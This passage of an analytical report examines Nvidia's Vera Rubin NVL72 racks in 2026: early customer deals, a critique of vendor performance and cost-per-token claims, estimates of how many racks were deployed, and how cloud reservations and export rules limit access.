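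Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's lab, followed in July with a deal for access to Vera Rubin. The deal would increase the lab's computing by an "order of magnitude" (about tenfold), according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Sutskever said the lab had research "worthy of scaling up" and that a large Nvidia computer would let it do so. He was describing future work, and the lab had not yet released a notable model.

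Nvidia invested in both companies as part of these deals, and it also has stakes in OpenAI and Mistral. Tech Times calls such arrangements "circular financing" because some of the money Nvidia invests can come back to it as chip purchases. Both sides also benefit from announcing large numbers. A gigawatt figure in a press release is therefore weaker evidence of deployment than a customer's description of one working rack.

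### Who will own and use Mistral's GPUs?

Under the agreement of 21 July, Mistral will supply computing capacity to Microsoft, the reverse of the usual arrangement between an AI lab and a cloud company. Mistral will add thousands of Vera Rubin GPUs in Europe, and Microsoft has committed billions of dollars to use part of that capacity. Microsoft and Mistral (2026) describe the equipment as Mistral's infrastructure, so Mistral will control it, but they do not specify whether Mistral will buy or lease the GPUs.

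Mistral will use the machines for its own models and rent capacity to its customers, while Microsoft will use its share to support its cloud and AI services. Azure customers will be able to develop software in Mistral's French data centres, according to Dastin's *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*.

The deal gives Microsoft more capacity in Europe without building all of it itself, while Mistral gets a large customer to help pay for its expansion toward its target of one gigawatt by 2030. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Dastin that the deal did not include a new financial stake in Mistral.

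The agreement also gives regulated industries an alternative to American-controlled infrastructure. Dastin notes that the need for one became more urgent in June, when the United States paused foreign access to two of Anthropic's advanced models. The alternative is only partly independent, since the chips are still American designs.

The size of the deployment is unclear, because "thousands" of GPUs could fill fewer than 30 racks or well over 100. NVIDIA mentioned "tens of thousands" in the same July post, but that figure includes Microsoft's European infrastructure as well as Mistral's.

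Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, declined to give Dastin details. At least some of Mistral's Rubin GPUs are due later, at a €1.2 billion data centre expected to open in Borlänge, Sweden, in 2027, according to *Microsoft-Backed Mistral Allocates €1.2 Billion for Swedish AI Data Center*, an article on a finance site. It is unclear whether the agreement with Microsoft includes that data centre.

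### Has anyone trained or served a released model on the racks?

Cognition's SWE-2 comes closest to being an example of a model served to users on Vera Rubin. If iXBT's report is right, the racks were running it for Devin's users by early October. Amazon's Ergo, a model with downloadable weights that AWS announced in December, has also run on Vera Rubin, but the reported run was a benchmark by Nvidia. Buck wrote that Ergo "can run on" AWS's Nvidia instances, but he did not say that any public Ergo service runs on Vera Rubin.

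The published training runs are benchmarks. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reported the platform's first MLPerf Training results on 16 November. In this industry benchmark, companies train standard models to a set level of accuracy and compare how long it takes. Nvidia's results that round included language models, image generation and post-training by reinforcement learning. They are good evidence that an NVL72 can complete a training job, but the models are trained for the test and aren't sold as products.

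No model trained on Vera Rubin has been released, which is unsurprising this early. Training a leading model from scratch can take months, and post-training and safety tests can add several more. A lab that started a large run on the production racks that began shipping in October would probably not release the model before 2027. Post-training an existing model is quicker, so the first released model with some Vera Rubin training may be one initially trained on older hardware.

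### Why labs seldom name their hardware

Competition is one likely reason for labs to withhold details of their training hardware. A rival that knows which GPUs a lab used, how many and for how long can estimate the model's training cost and efficiency. Labs also negotiate with several chip suppliers at once, and publicly depending on one would weaken their bargaining position with it.

There is also often no simple answer, because a lab may train a model on one cluster, improve it on another and serve it from several more. OpenAI has its own inference chip, Jalapeño, as well as Nvidia's GPUs. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) reported in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that, on several open models, Jalapeño beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test. If OpenAI uses Jalapeño alongside Blackwell and Rubin, two people asking the same model the same question could get answers from different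 hardware.

Companies name the hardware when it helps them sell something. OpenAI was charging for speed with Astra Ultrafast, and Nvidia could advertise its part in providing that speed. Google regularly discloses that it trains its Gemini models on TPUs, which it also rents to customers.

The known early users of Vera Rubin are mostly companies that Nvidia or a cloud provider wanted to advertise. Ineffable, Cognition, WPP and Datadog all appeared in suppliers' announcements. Meta's contract is an exception, since CoreWeave disclosed it in a regulatory filing. A larger lab could have started earlier without announcing it.

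## How much faster or cheaper have the first racks proved?

In July 2026 CoreWeave reported that a Vera Rubin NVL72 produced ten times as many tokens per second per megawatt as a GB200 NVL72. That comparison used one fast response speed and a GB200 rack running 2025 software. Compared with a GB300 rack running mid-2026 software, the Vera Rubin rack produced about twice as many tokens per second per megawatt at ordinary speeds and about four times as many at faster ones. In the industry benchmark MLPerf, one Vera Rubin rack did between 1.75 and 3.7 times the work of a GB300 rack.

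It is unclear whether customers pay less per token, because the published cost figures are either estimates of the cost of owning the racks or Nvidia's own claims.

### Why response speed matters

A data centre can usually draw only a limited amount of power from the grid, so its owner's income depends on how many tokens each megawatt produces.

A figure for tokens per megawatt means little without a response speed. A GPU can serve many users at once by processing their requests as a batch. A larger batch produces more tokens in total, but each user waits longer for the next token. In an example from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026), raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cuts the output of each GPU from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200.

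Every system therefore has a curve of results, and one rack's lead over another can be twofold at one speed and tenfold at another.

### CoreWeave's tenfold result

CoreWeave tested the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model in the four-bit NVFP4 format on both racks. It compared them at the same response speed, about 150 tokens per second per user according to Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*. That is about 50% faster than the "fast modes" AI companies sell for their leading models. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, with no follow-up questions.

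CoreWeave says both racks also used the same main optimisations. They spread the model's experts over many GPUs and used separate GPUs for reading prompts and writing answers. They also used multi-token prediction, in which the model drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them.

The GB200 results date from 2025, which weakens the comparison because software for these racks improves quickly. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia doubles down on AI factories* (2026) reported that optimisation had raised the GB200's throughput per megawatt more than fourfold in three months. According to Nvidia (2026), the GB300's performance on one DeepSeek-R1 test improved by up to 2.7 times in six months on the same hardware.

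Ibarra and colleagues therefore also compared CoreWeave's Rubin figures with their own July 2026 results for the Blackwell racks. The table gives Rubin's lead in output tokens per second per megawatt.

| Speed for each user | Lead over GB200, 2025 software | Lead over GB300, July 2026 software |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 tokens/s | Under 3x at low speeds | About 2x |
| 150 tokens/s | About 10x | Between 2x and 4x |
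| 200 tokens/s | About 6x | About 4x |
| 300 tokens/s | GB200 cannot reach this speed | 5.4x |
| 350 tokens/s | GB200 cannot reach this speed | GB300 cannot reach this speed |

The 5.4 in the table is inflated because it compares the systems at 300 tokens per second, the very end of the GB300's range, where the GB300 can serve very few users. The article's introduction gives 5.4 as the lead over the GB200, but its detailed comparison gives it as the lead over the GB300, and the GB200 could not run at 300 tokens per second at all.

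The July 2026 column is the right comparison for someone choosing between racks today, because they would run current software on either one. The 2025 baseline is also defensible, because it compares the two machines at a similar age and Rubin's software should improve too.

CoreWeave's chart shows a gain that peaks at about tenfold in the middle of the curve and is smaller on either side. This contradicts Futurum Group, which wrote that CoreWeave had measured the tenfold gain across the whole curve and took this as a sign that CoreWeave had not picked a favorable point.

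CoreWeave used an engineering sample from Dell with no scale-out network, so the test did not measure how a cluster performs. SemiAnalysis had not verified the numbers. But DeepSeek-R1 is an old and fairly small model by 2026 standards, and Ibarra and colleagues expect Rubin's lead to be larger on models with several trillion parameters.

#### How "per megawatt" became plain output

Some news reports left out that the tenfold gain was in output per megawatt. The Next Web wrote that CoreWeave's racks were "delivering ten times the token output of the previous generation", which sounds like a comparison of one rack with another.

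Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers 10 Times More AI Token Throughput Than Blackwell* made a larger error. It reported 800,000 tokens per second for Rubin and 80,000 for the GB200 in a "150MW deployment". That much power would run 600 Rubin racks at 250 kilowatts each, so each rack would produce only about 1,300 tokens per second. A single rack produced more than 650,000 in MLPerf's most demanding DeepSeek-R1 test. The 150-megawatt figure is probably a misreading of 150 tokens per second per user.

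### How can 2.3 times the compute give ten times the tokens?

AWS's P7-VeraRubin UltraServer has 2.3 times the GPU compute of its GB300 predecessor, according to Buck. That seems hard to reconcile with a tenfold gain, and converting CoreWeave's result to a gain per rack widens the gap.

The gain per rack is the gain per megawatt multiplied by the ratio of the two racks' power draw. The power figures can be worked out from the estimates Ibarra and colleagues published:

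1. At 350 tokens per second per user, a Rubin rack produces 70,703 tokens per second per megawatt, at a cost of $4.18 per million tokens. Owning and running one Rubin GPU costs $3.57 an hour. At those costs, each GPU must produce about 237 tokens per second and account for about 3.4 kilowatts. The 72 GPUs in a rack therefore need about 240 kilowatts, close to the 250 that CoreWeave's Salanki gave as the maximum.
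2. At 150 tokens per second, Rubin's lead over the 2025 GB200 results is about ten per megawatt and eight per dollar. A GB200 GPU costs $1.84 an hour, about half as much as a Rubin GPU. Those leads are consistent only if a Rubin rack draws about 1.5 times the power of a GB200 rack, which puts the GB200 rack at about 155 kilowatts.
3. Ten times 1.5 is 15.

In CoreWeave's test, one Rubin rack produced roughly 15 times as many tokens as one GB200 rack. If The Next Web's "ten times" compared racks, it was too low. The figure of 15 is approximate because the leads are rounded and the power figures are estimates of how much supply a data centre must set aside, including cooling.

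Part of the mismatch with 2.3 arises because AWS compared its racks with the GB300, while CoreWeave used the slower GB200. Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast as the GB200 on dense four-bit arithmetic. Its advantage over the GB300 also depends on the type of arithmetic. In *Vera Rubin NVL72*, the blogger chuanli11 (2026) lists Nvidia's claims as ranging from 1.6 to 5 times.

That still leaves a factor of about four to explain.

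To generate a token, the GPUs have to read from memory the parts of the model that the token uses. With small batches, they spend more time on this reading than on arithmetic. Ibarra and colleagues put Rubin's memory bandwidth at 2.8 times that of the GB300's GPUs, but that was before Nvidia cut Rubin's specification in October. At 19.2 TB/s, the advantage is about 2.4 times, which is smaller than the compute advantage over the GB200, so bandwidth alone can't account for the missing factor.

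NVLink, which connects the GPUs, is about 1.7 times as fast as before. Rubin GPUs also need fewer back-and-forth messages to send each other data, which cuts the delay. This matters most at high response speeds, where there is little time for each token.

Number formats explain little of CoreWeave's result, because both racks used NVFP4. Rubin can also store a model's weights in about three bits each and skip half the values in some calculations. CoreWeave doesn't seem to have used the skipping feature, and Nvidia has published no accuracy data for it. Both features could widen the gap between the racks later.

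At 150 tokens per second, Rubin's lead per megawatt falls from tenfold to between twofold and fourfold when the comparison is with a GB300 running current software. The older rack and software in the tenfold comparison therefore account for a factor of 2.5 to 5.

A modest improvement in hardware can let a rack serve many more users if the old rack could barely meet the required response speed. Suppose every user must receive a token every 10 milliseconds. The old rack spends 8 milliseconds on work that takes the same time for any number of users, such as reading the model from memory. Each user adds 0.1 milliseconds, so the remaining 2 milliseconds are enough for 20 users. A new rack that is twice as fast at everything spends 4 milliseconds on the fixed work and 0.05 on each user, so the remaining 6 milliseconds are enough for 120 users.

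In an invented example, the new rack is twice as fast and serves six times as many people. But if users accept a token every 50 milliseconds, the old rack can serve 420 people and the new one 920, only 2.2 times as many. The measured curves have the same pattern.

At up to 100 tokens per second, Rubin performs about twice as well as an up-to-date GB300 per megawatt and roughly three times as well per rack. These gains are close to the improvements in compute and memory bandwidth.

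### Results from MLPerf and other tests

MLPerf is the best check on CoreWeave's result. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, sets the models, accuracy targets and time limits, though the companies run the tests themselves. Vera Rubin first appeared in MLPerf's inference results in September. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* advertises "up to 3.7x higher throughput" than the GB300.

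According to the full results in Nvidia's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub*, the 3.7-times gain came from Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images as well as text, when it had to answer within 1.5 seconds. With no time limit, the gain on the same model was 1.8 times.

On DeepSeek-R1, a Rubin rack produced 1.18 million tokens per second with no time limit, 1.75 times as many as a GB300 rack. When each user had to receive at least 67 tokens per second, the Rubin rack produced 2.5 times as many as the GB300. Rubin's lead also grew with speed in CoreWeave's test.

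MLPerf's gains are per rack, and they are smaller per megawatt because a Rubin rack draws more power than a GB300 rack. Nvidia's figures for the GB300 imply about 154 kilowatts per rack. If a Rubin rack draws 240 kilowatts, the 1.75-fold gain falls to 1.1-fold per megawatt, and the 2.5-fold gain to 1.6-fold. Nvidia says that with MaxLPS, its system for managing power across a data centre, 100 megawatts can supply 40,000 Rubin GPUs. That is about 180 kilowatts per rack, which would make the gains per megawatt 1.5-fold and 2.1-fold.

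Nvidia made a much larger claim in August. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark that replays recorded sessions of the coding agent Claude Code, including the pauses while the agent uses tools. At 160 tokens per second per user, Nvidia measured up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of a GB300.

Agents carry a long history from one step to the next, with a median input of 140,000 tokens in AgentX, so the test strains memory far more than CoreWeave's did. That could explain some of the difference, though not through GPU memory capacity, since Rubin and GB300 GPUs both have 288 GB. More likely, the GB300 was close to its speed limit, where ratios grow quickly. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the result when Nvidia published it.

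Cognition's tests are the only ones by a named customer, and they showed gains well below tenfold. On SWE-2, the company measured up to 4.8 times the total tokens of a GB200 rack, Patrizio reported. Its reinforcement-learning work produced 3.8 times as many output tokens, a figure that iXBT gives per GPU. If the new rack draws 1.5 times the power, 4.8 times the tokens would be about 3.2 times as many per megawatt. In July, CoreWeave wrote that an unnamed coding-agent company expected a per-GPU gain similar to the tenfold one. If that company was Cognition, it measured about half the gain it expected.

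Nvidia's test of Amazon's Ergo model is the hardest to interpret. Buck reported a tenfold "performance increase with high interactivity" over the GB300. He did not give the response speed or number format, or say whether the gain was per GPU, per rack or per megawatt.

| Test run by | Model | Baseline | Metric | Speed or time limit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | DeepSeek-R1 | GB200, 2025 software | Output tokens/s per megawatt | About 150 tokens/s per user | 10x |
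| Nvidia, for MLPerf | DeepSeek-R1 | GB300 | Tokens/s per rack | None | 1.75x |
| Nvidia, for MLPerf | DeepSeek-R1 | GB300 | Tokens/s per rack | At least 12.5 tokens/s per user | 2.3x |
| Nvidia, for MLPerf | DeepSeek-R1 | GB300 | Tokens/s per rack | At least 67 tokens/s per user | 2.5x |
| Nvidia, for MLPerf | Qwen3-VL | GB300 | Queries/s per rack | Answer within 1.5 seconds | 3.7x |
| Nvidia, on AgentX | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GB300 | Throughput per megawatt | 160 tokens/s per user | Up to 30x |
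| Cognition | SWE-2 | GB200 | Total tokens | Not given | Up to 4.8x |
| Nvidia | Amazon Ergo | GB300 | "Performance" | "High interactivity" | 10x |

Nvidia had promised to submit verifiable results to InferenceX, SemiAnalysis' public benchmark, by the end of September. SemiAnalysis was still waiting for them on 10 August. The MLPerf entries are "preview" submissions, a category for systems not yet on general sale.

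### Is the cost per token really one-tenth?

Nvidia advertises on its product page that the Vera Rubin NVL72 has one-tenth the GB200's cost per million tokens. The claim applies to one model, Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking, with 32,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output. Nvidia says on the page that the performance is "subject to change".

Nvidia first made the tenfold claim as a forecast, writing in an earlier post that Rubin was "set to deliver" ten times the throughput per megawatt, "translating into one-tenth the cost per million tokens". Futurum Group describes the tenfold figure at launch as internal modelling. CoreWeave later measured a tenfold gain, but with a different model and much shorter requests, and it did not measure cost. Nvidia has also made both claims for Google's A5X instance, without reporting a test on it.

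In CoreWeave's test, Rubin racks produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as GB200 racks. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a megawatt of Rubin racks costs about a quarter more, so each token cost about an eighth as much, rather than a tenth.

The saving is much smaller when the GB200 runs July 2026 software. A token on Rubin then costs about two-thirds as much as on the GB200 at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, and a third as much at 200 to 250. To cut the cost to a tenth, a Rubin GPU would have to produce more than 19 times as many tokens as a GB200 GPU.

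Nvidia's newer claim, in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, is that costs are up to 35 times lower than on the GB300. This claim rests on the same AgentX measurements as the 30-fold gain per megawatt. It is odd that the cost advantage is larger than the power advantage, because Ibarra and colleagues found a larger advantage in power than in cost. The two maximum figures may come from different response speeds, or Nvidia may have assumed a lower price for its own racks.

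The largest savings all come at high speeds, so they matter most to companies that charge extra for fast answers and much less to those that run jobs overnight.

### Training

Nvidia projects that Vera Rubin can train a large mixture-of-experts model with a quarter of the GPUs that a GB200 system needs. Its example is a model with 10 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens in one month. Nobody has reported such a training run on the racks.

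The projected fourfold gain in training is more plausible than the larger inference claims. Training processes huge batches with no user waiting, so it depends more on raw computing power than inference does. Rubin has about 3.5 times as much of that power as the GB200, so memory, links and software need to add only a small further improvement.

Cognition's 3.8-fold gain in reinforcement learning is close to the projection, but the two figures measure different things. Cognition's figure covers the tokens the model generates while attempting tasks, not the step that updates the model afterwards.

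The MLPerf Training results of 16 November are a better place to look for evidence. Any comparison should use equal numbers of GPUs. In the previous round, in June, the GB300 was up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 with the same number of GPUs, so any Vera Rubin gain over the GB300 should be well below fourfold.

### Do customers pay less per token?

The estimates assume that owning a GPU costs $1.84 an hour for a GB200, $2.36 for a GB300 and $3.57 for a Rubin. These costs are a poor guide to rental prices, as CoreWeave's on-demand price for a GB200 works out at $13.77 per GPU-hour, more than seven times the estimated ownership cost.

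A customer saves money only if the rent rises by less than the output. If a customer gets Cognition's best result, 4.8 times the tokens, and a Rubin GPU rents for twice as much as a GB200, the cost per token falls by 58%. At 4.8 times the rent, the customer saves nothing and the cloud provider keeps the whole benefit.

CoreWeave's tight supply probably lets it charge well above its costs, but Vera Rubin has no public price, so the ratio of the two rents is unknown. Comparing AWS's Capacity Block prices for P7-VeraRubin and its GB300 racks would be a direct test. If the Rubin block costs less than about 1.75 times as much as the GB300 block, customers would save money running DeepSeek-R1 even in the slowest MLPerf test.

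## How much capacity was in place, and who could get it?

Neither Nvidia nor any cloud provider seems to have published how many Vera Rubin NVL72 racks were in use by early December 2026. Nvidia reported nearly $20 billion of Vera Rubin revenue for the quarter that ended on 25 October, enough to pay for roughly 2,000 to 4,000 racks. Many of those were probably still in factories or in transit when the quarter ended.

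Announcements often include much larger numbers, up to 2 million GPUs, but these are network limits, plans or orders for later years. Large customers had already reserved most cloud capacity, so a smaller company could be unable to get a rack even when the racks were formally on sale.

### What Nvidia disclosed

In its quarterly results on 17 November, Nvidia announced that the NVL72 "has shipped" and that total revenue had risen to $115.8 billion, from $96.2 billion the quarter before. The company did not say how many systems had shipped or what their average price was, as Blackwood (2026) noted in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*.

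Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive when Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, told investors that the Rubin platform had earned nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of volume deliveries, according to East Money's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese report with a translated transcript of the call. That is just under 19% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, also reported $390 billion of commitments. East Money describes these as purchase commitments, meaning orders Nvidia has placed with its own suppliers. They indicate how much Nvidia expects to build, but not how many racks customers had.

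Nvidia's quarterly filing could add some detail, such as the value of goods the company had not yet delivered. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* that Nvidia had put the filing off to "the coming weeks".

### How many racks would $20 billion buy?

We don't have the price of a rack, but Ibarra and colleagues estimated that owning and running one Rubin GPU costs $3.57 an hour. For a rack of 72, that comes to about $11 million over five years, including power and the building, so the rack itself should cost less.

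$20 billion would buy 2,000 racks (144,000 GPUs) at $10 million each, or 4,000 racks (288,000 GPUs) at $5 million each. These rough estimates could be too high, because the platform's revenue may include Vera CPU servers, switches and eight-GPU machines, which would leave less for NVL72s. They could also be too low, because server makers such as Dell add their own parts and profit, so Nvidia earns less than the full price of each rack.

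Timing is a bigger problem. In late October, Nvidia said the racks had started shipping to customers the previous week, and its quarter ended on 25 October. It is very unlikely that thousands of finished racks left the factories in about a week. Nvidia probably recorded much of the revenue when it delivered chips and boards to server makers, who then had to build and test the racks.

Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reported that hyperscalers brought Vera Rubin "into production in about a month", half the time they needed for Grace Blackwell. If that month runs from delivery to first use by customers, a rack delivered in early November could have been in use by early December. Therefore, between several hundred and a few thousand racks were probably in use by then, but nobody outside the companies can narrow that range much.

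Nvidia's results don't break down the racks by cloud provider. Blackwood lists racks operating at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Azure, Oracle and Nebius, the same five providers as Nvidia's revised July list. AWS is missing even though it opened its service two weeks after Blackwood's list, so Nvidia may have reused the July one.

### What analysts expected

In April, the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce cut its forecast of Rubin's share of Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments in 2026 from 29% to 22%, and raised Blackwell's from 61% to 71% (*Rubin Faces Delay Risks Amid Ongoing Supply Chain Adjustments*, 2026). It attributed the cut to the time needed to approve the new HBM4 memory, the change to ConnectX-9 network cards, higher power consumption and more demanding liquid cooling.

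Even 22% now looks high. Rubin earned just under 19% of data-centre revenue in the August-to-October quarter and presumably very little before that. In August, TrendForce's *NVIDIA's AI Rack Transition Accelerates* (2026) put the average price of a Vera Rubin system at roughly double that of a GB300. If each Rubin GPU brought in twice as much revenue as an older one, Rubin made up only about 10% of the GPUs sold that quarter. Rubin shipments would have had to rise very steeply in November and December for its full-year share to reach 22%. TrendForce may count GPUs at an earlier point in the supply chain than the one at which Nvidia records revenue.

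According to the August forecast, GB300 racks would lead shipments in 2026 and Vera Rubin racks would overtake them in 2027, so most companies that rented new Nvidia hardware in 2026 probably got Blackwell.

TrendForce also forecast that racks from the two generations would be worth more than $710 billion in 2027, up 214%. That implies about $226 billion for 2026, more than ten times Nvidia's Rubin revenue for the quarter.

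### Network limits, plans and orders

Announced GPU totals are easier to compare when divided by the 72 GPUs in each rack.

| Announcement | GPUs | Racks of 72 | What the number is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google A5X, one site | 80,000 | 1,111 | Network limit |
| Google A5X, several sites | 960,000 | 13,333 | Network limit |
| CoreWeave's Ethernet design | Over 120,000 | About 1,670 | Network limit |
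| Noetra, Japan | 27,500 | 382 | Planned system |
| AWS, for 2027 and 2028 | 2 million | Up to 27,778 | Order across several products |

A network's maximum size depends on how many ports its switches have. In CoreWeave's design, each switch has 128 ports, and each port can be split into four slower links, for a total of 512 links per switch. A lower-tier switch uses half its links for GPUs and half for the upper tier, so it connects 256 GPUs. Each upper-tier switch can reach 512 lower-tier switches, so the network can connect 512 × 256, or 131,072, GPUs. This is consistent with CoreWeave's figure of over 120,000.

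The calculation would give the same answer if CoreWeave had bought only one rack. A high limit is still useful to customers, because a cloud can keep adding racks to a cluster without redesigning the network. At 250 kilowatts per rack, a cluster at Google's limit of 960,000 GPUs would draw about 3.3 gigawatts, far more than all the racks that $20 billion could buy.

Noetra's figure of 27,500 GPUs is for a specific planned system, so it is a better guide to future demand than Google's limits. At 250 kilowatts per rack, the system would need about 95 megawatts.

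AWS's order for 2 million more Nvidia GPUs is the largest number in the table, but it covers several products and deliveries over two years. AWS already offers Rubin GPUs in eight-GPU machines as well as in the NVL72. According to Kerravala, Nvidia plans to release Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and its next generation, Feynman, in 2028, so part of the order could be for later chips. AWS would have the 27,778 racks listed in the table only if every GPU went into an NVL72, which is very unlikely.

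### Which clouds get racks first?

Nvidia charges all customers the same prices and allocates supply mainly by how ready their data centres are and whether they have the money, according to East Money's summary of the November call. A cloud provider therefore can't get racks sooner by offering to pay more for them.

This way of allocating racks still favours companies that can finance and build data centres well ahead of delivery. A smaller cloud provider may have customers waiting but no site with enough power. The approach is reasonable if the aim is to get racks running quickly, because they can't be used in an unfinished building.

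Nvidia also influences who is ready by guaranteeing other companies' obligations. These guarantees total $118 billion, East Money reports, and include conditional support for specialist clouds. TrendForce describes a large example, an Ohio campus where OpenAI will lease 8 gigawatts of computing capacity. Nvidia has guaranteed part of the value of the first 4.25 gigawatts, with its payments capped at $105 billion, and will be the site's only supplier of computing hardware. Eight gigawatts could power about 32,000 racks at 250 kilowatts each, but this too is future capacity, and much of it may use later chips.

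TrendForce expected the five largest North American cloud companies to buy about 60% of Nvidia's racks in 2026, down from about 70% in 2025. It attributed the expected drop to demand from companies such as CoreWeave and from Elon Musk's companies.

Nvidia's figures are broadly consistent with this. Hyperscalers accounted for $60 billion, or about 56%, of its data-centre revenue in the quarter, and specialist AI clouds, industry and other businesses accounted for the other $47 billion. Kress said growth in the second group came mainly from Vera Rubin deliveries to leading specialist clouds and from AI labs that had started building their own data centres. Some of the racks will therefore never be available to rent.

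### "Generally available" when most capacity is already sold

AWS had already sold most of its 2027 capacity when it opened its NVL72 service on 1 December, so general availability didn't guarantee that a customer could get a machine. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said on a podcast released on 23 October that 2026 was sold out, 2027 was "largely sold out" and a "good chunk" of 2028 had been sold too, according to The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says*.

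Jassy was talking about AWS as a whole, so his remarks do not show how many Vera Rubin racks customers had reserved. But the newest hardware was probably no easier to get than the rest. Building more capacity would also take time. Reuters' *Amazon cloud capacity sold out through 2027, CEO Jassy says* (2026) reported that Amazon had planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, and that Jassy thought it could sensibly invest "a lot more".

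#### How reservations favour large buyers

A large customer, such as an AI lab, commits to pay for a set amount of computing over several years. The cloud provider can then order hardware knowing it has a buyer, and the promised income helps it borrow. When the racks arrive, the provider assigns them to that customer, and they may never be available for others to rent.

Suppose a cloud expects 100 racks in one region. One lab has reserved 80 and another 15, which leaves five for everyone else. A startup that needs one rack for two weeks might get one if it is flexible about dates, but a company that wants six at once can't get them.

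A small customer also has less to offer a cloud, because if it leaves after two weeks, the rack may sit idle until the cloud finds another tenant. That risk matters less when demand is high. Kress said Nvidia hardware was fully in use at every hyperscaler and specialist cloud the company serves. She has an interest in describing demand as strong, but her account is consistent with Jassy's and with CoreWeave's statement in August that its near-term capacity was effectively sold out.

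Long contracts also protect customers from rising rents, so a company that fixed its price early can pay far less than a new customer for the same hardware. According to Kress, customers renewing multi-year agreements for Hopper GPUs, the generation before Blackwell, were paying up to twice the original price. Rents for the B300, the GPU used in GB300 racks, had risen more than 60% since its launch.

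#### What clouds hold back

AWS does not sell all its capacity in advance. "We always leave a certain amount for on demand," Jassy said, and he mentioned EC2 and Bedrock, AWS's inference service. He did not say how much AWS leaves or whether it includes any Vera Rubin racks.

The capacity AWS reserves for on-demand use may not be enough. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reported that engineers discussing Jassy's remarks had trouble getting even ordinary EC2 machines on demand and described similar shortages at other clouds. These are anecdotes, and a shortage of ordinary servers can have different causes from a shortage of GPUs. Still, they are a reason not to assume that customers can start an NVL72 whenever they need one.

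AWS's Capacity Blocks give smaller customers a better chance of getting capacity because they do not require a commitment of several years. The wait for a block would be a good measure of how open the service is. "Generally available" would mean much more in practice if a new customer could book a whole UltraServer within a few weeks than if the first free block were months away.

A company that only needs a model's answers can avoid the problem by using Bedrock, where it pays for the output and AWS chooses the hardware. Kress said token prices had fallen by almost 60% since May, even as GPU rents rose. Vera Rubin can't have caused much of that fall, because so few racks were in use before the autumn. Better software and competition between models are more likely causes. For now, buying tokens is a cheaper and easier way for most companies to benefit from new hardware than renting a rack.

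### Limits on Chinese customers

Some companies also face a legal barrier. Since 19 November, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A cloud provider outside China with available Vera Rubin racks may therefore need a licence before renting many of them to a Chinese AI lab.
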